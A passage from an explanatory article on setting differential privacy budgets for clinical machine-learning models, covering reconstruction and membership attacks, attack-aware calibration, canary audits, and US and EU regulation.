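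The coordinator in this test was unusually powerful. With RadImageNet's real batch size of 3,328, the attack recovered fewer than 5% of the images even without noise. A hospital that checked the network it received would also notice the extra layers.

### Why the same noise can hide an image but not its membership

In the simplest version of this attack, the gradient is a copy of one image. If the image has 150,000 pixel values and DP-SGD clips the gradient to length C, a typical entry is about C/387, because 387 is about the square root of 150,000. At ε = 10⁹ on HAM10000, the noise multiplier in the attack was 0.02, so the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of C/50. This is almost eight times the size of a typical entry, which is enough to hide the image.

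Someone who already has the image can combine the evidence from all 150,000 entries by measuring how far the noisy gradient points in the direction of the image's own gradient. The signal in that direction is C and the noise is still C/50, so the signal is 50 standard deviations and the attacker can be practically certain that the image was in the training data.

An attacker who knows what such images usually look like needs less information from the gradient. In *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models*, Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) gave the noisy copy to a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. The model recovered far more than one would expect from Ziller and colleagues' analysis, which assumes no such knowledge. It worked less well when it had been trained on a different kind of image, for example when they used a model trained on everyday photographs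 to restore chest X-rays.

Schwethelm and colleagues measured privacy by the signal-to-noise ratio, which corresponds to μ for a single noisy gradient. At a ratio of 5 or below, the reconstructed images resembled the originals no more than unrelated images did. But a μ of 5 allows a membership attack with an AUC above 0.99.

Ziller and colleagues consider membership attacks much less relevant in practice because the attacker must already have the record, but they accept that smaller privacy budgets are necessary where membership itself needs protection. The most exposed patients in the *Nature* audit need that protection, and Knolle and colleagues conclude that it requires guarantees that are patient-level and stronger than earlier work had suggested.

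Georgios Kaissis and Daniel Rueckert co-authored both papers, and the results are compatible. One paper shows that a particular reconstruction attack fails at almost any privacy budget, and the other shows that membership attacks can succeed against the most exposed patients. A hospital concerned mainly about membership inference therefore can't use the reconstruction result to justify a large ε.

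### Choosing a limit on the attack instead of ε

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues call the choice of budget a policy decision that technical work can inform by calculating the risk at each budget. Developers often rely on convention instead. Kulynych and colleagues describe an ε below 10 as a common rule of thumb in deep learning, although there are few established guidelines.

A hospital can choose how much noise to add based on how much attack success it will accept. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes setting the attack's highest acceptable true positive rate at a low false positive rate, then searching for the least noise that guarantees the attack won't exceed it. The search takes about a minute for a run of 10,000 steps.

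Suppose a hospital wants no attack to identify more than 5% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. If it converts this limit using ε alone, it needs ε = 1.6. The Gaussian curve gives the same protection with μ = 0.68, or an ε of about 2.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. A single release with Gaussian noise then needs about 40% less noise. In Kulynych and colleagues' simulations of DP-SGD, the reduction was as much as half.

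Some researchers limit the attacker's advantage, which is the largest gap between the true and false positive rates. A hospital that wanted an advantage of at most 50 percentage points could guarantee it with e^ε = 3, which would also limit the true positive rate to 30% at a false positive rate of 10%. If it limited only the advantage, the true positive rate there could reach 60%. Because of this increase, which is smaller for Gaussian noise, Kulynych and colleagues recommend limiting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate instead. They leave open which rates would satisfy data protection law.

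Under the method in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026), the hospital decides how far a release may raise the odds that an attacker assigns to a sensitive fact, and converts that limit into ε. This requires a judgement about what attackers already know, and that judgement can be wrong.

Cyffers (2025) argues in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that the hard part of choosing ε is estimating the risk in context, which any rigorous privacy method has to do. Critics sometimes treat this difficulty as a reason to prefer other methods, but removing names from records, for example, leaves the remaining risk unmeasured.

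### Two models that need different budgets

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of 500,000 patients from its region and runs it only behind its own firewall. Membership in the training data reveals little more than that someone was once a patient there. The greater dangers are that the model will reproduce part of a note or help a curious employee infer a missing diagnosis.

A patient-level ε of 8 could be a reasonable compromise here if a smaller value made the model much less accurate. An attacker guessing among 100 equally likely codes would still succeed at most about 26% of the time, and most real attacks would succeed less often. But the hospital should choose the budget with later uses in mind, because it can't add protection to a model it has already released.

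Suppose a cancer centre trains a model on 5,000 breast cancer patients and publishes the weights. An employer who has one woman's biopsy image or blood results, but not her diagnosis, could learn that she has cancer by inferring that her data was in the training set. A huge ε that prevents the reconstruction of images would not protect her from this inference.

Say the employer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that she was in the data, and the centre wants to keep that estimate below 20%. The odds can then rise from 1:9 to at most 1:4, a factor of 2.25, so ε can be at most about 0.8. The guarantee has to cover all her records together.

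That budget would be very hard to meet. With a hundredth of the patients and a tenth of the ε, the noise in each averaged gradient would be 1,000 times as large as in the first model, assuming the same δ, clipping limit and number of steps. The centre would probably have to pool data with other hospitals, train only a small adapter on top of a model already trained on similar images, or keep the weights private.

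It could also add patients without cancer to the training data. If they made up half of the data, membership would no longer prove that someone had cancer. Membership would still be informative, though, and an attacker might infer the diagnosis in another way, so adding these patients would not replace the guarantee.

### Auditing the software with planted records

The calculated ε is correct only if the software clips every gradient and adds the right noise. An auditor can test this by planting invented records, often called canaries.

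1. Invent 1,000 patients with combinations of results so unusual that a model could learn them only by memorising them.
2. Flip a coin for each one and add those that land heads to the training data.
3. Train the model with the software under test.
4. Run a membership attack on all 1,000 and guess "in" or "out" for the 100 with the clearest scores.

The odds for each invented patient are even before training, and under the guarantee the model can change them by at most a factor of e^ε. Ignoring δ, each guess therefore has a probability of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of being right, which is 73% for ε = 1. If the auditor gets 90 of the 100 right, the claim of ε = 1 is almost certainly false. The result would show with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.6.

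If the auditor gets only 55 right, the true ε could be 1, or it could be 10 and the attack was weak. An audit can disprove a privacy claim but can't confirm it. Gomez and colleagues report a near-perfect match when auditors design the whole dataset, which suggests that the accounting method doesn't overestimate ε but doesn't show whether a particular hospital's software is correct.

The planted records also have to match the unit of privacy. If real patients can contribute 18 images each, the invented patients should too, or the audit will test only protection for single images. An audit of one training run will not detect that the developer left 20 trial runs out of the total.

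Invented patient records could introduce medical errors into a clinical model, so the auditor should add them to the training data of a separate copy. Training that copy on public data avoids any further privacy loss for the hospital's patients and still reveals most programming errors.

### American rules

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs identifiable health information held by healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. Its privacy rule regulates records and does not mention differential privacy. The rule's two methods of de-identification do not fit trained models well.

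An organisation that relies on Safe Harbor must remove the listed identifiers and have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that evidence of a model reproducing patients' information could cast doubt on whether the second condition is met, though how it applies to models is legally uncertain. This gives developers an incentive not to test for leaks, because testing could produce such evidence.

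Expert Determination leaves more room for differential privacy. The federal guidance sets no numerical threshold for the "very small" risk that the expert has to document. A limit on attack success gives the expert a number to work with, but the expert must still judge how an attack could lead to identification and whether the remaining risk is small enough.

The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its final guidelines for evaluating differential privacy claims, SP 800-226, in March 2025. The guidelines are voluntary and do not require a particular ε. Evaluators who follow them should check the unit of privacy, the software and the security of the raw data as well as the privacy budget.

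### European rules

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not mention differential privacy either. It applies to information about anyone who can be identified by means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. Singling a person out can count as identifying them, even without a name. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with names replaced by codes can be personal data for the organisation that holds the key, but not necessarily for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. Two months later, the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR.

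Ziller and colleagues' claim that differential privacy satisfies the GDPR's requirements on re-identification is too general, because the definition allows any finite ε. A model with ε = 10⁹ formally meets the definition, but the guarantee rules out practically nothing.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. The model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract training data about individuals from it, or obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident.

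The opinion lists differential privacy as one technique that regulators can take into account, and membership inference as one of the attacks a developer should test. It does not specify an acceptable ε or attack success rate. A small patient-level ε would support a claim of anonymity, but the claim would be much harder to defend for a public cancer model with ε = 8, because that value does not rule out a strong membership attack.

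A hospital that trains a model on identifiable records needs a legal basis and must respect the limits on reusing patients' data, even if the resulting model is perfectly anonymous. Doctors raised this kind of objection to NHS England's Foresight project.

The EU AI Act adds duties such as risk management and documentation for high-risk systems. Clinical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside certification, or a safety component of one. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that the Act sets no thresholds for memorisation, reconstruction or membership inference. Supporters of differential privacy argue that it suits a risk-based law because it quantifies the risk, but the Act does not require it.

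The European Health Data Space, a regulation on sharing health records, came into force in March 2025. Most of its rules on reusing records for research will apply from March 2029. Approved users will be able to train algorithms inside secure computing environments but take out only non-personal data. They will therefore be able to take out a trained model only if it counts as anonymous. A privacy guarantee could become important evidence of that, although the regulation doesn't set a value for ε.

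### What a developer could show a regulator

In *We Need a Standard* (2025), experts on differential privacy listed nine kinds of information that a privacy label should contain, including the unit of privacy, the training settings, the model's usefulness and the results of practical attacks. The developer of a clinical model could provide the following.

- The ε, δ and μ for each patient, added up over every training run that used the same people
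- The highest possible success rate for each attack that matters, with the assumptions about what the attacker already knows
- The accounting method and the way the software formed batches
- The results of an audit with planted records and of a test for extraction
- Accuracy for all patients and for small groups, with and without privacy
- Who can use the model, and whether they can download it

The value of ε alone is easy to manipulate. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) points out that a developer can report a smaller ε for the same guarantee by choosing a larger δ. For example, a model with μ = 0.92 has an ε of about 6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and 2.8 at δ = 10⁻³.

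Reporting μ avoids this for DP-SGD, but the same paper warns that μ can overstate the risk of methods that don't use Gaussian noise. Publishing the full curve of true and false positive rates is the most complete option, but it is harder to interpret and compare, a drawback the NIST guidelines discuss.

### Can access controls replace the noise?

Access controls do not reduce diagnostic accuracy, and for some models they may be enough. A hospital can restrict a model to named staff, log and limit their queries, and forbid attacks by contract. For vulnerable models, Knolle and colleagues recommend verifiable protection, strict access controls, or both. Under the European Data Protection Board's opinion, regulators may also consider who can access a model when they judge whether it is anonymous.

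Access controls would stop most outsiders from attacking the regional model behind the firewall, but they would work less well against an employee with a legitimate account. A limit of 100 queries a day would not protect a colleague or former partner whose record the employee already has, because a membership attack may need only one query. The hospital could hide the model's confidence scores, but doctors may need them, and the labels alone can still reveal something about whose records were in the training data.

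Access controls also do not prevent accidental leaks to authorised users, such as a misplaced autocomplete suggestion. Tonekaboni and colleagues treat output filters as a supplementary safeguard because the filters leave memorised information in the model, where repeated or reworded queries may still retrieve it.

Access controls can't protect the cancer model once its weights are public, and they stop protecting a private model if someone steals it or the hospital later shares it. A hospital that relies on them instead of noise should secure the weights as carefully as the patient records, and expect to retrain the model with differential privacy before releasing it.
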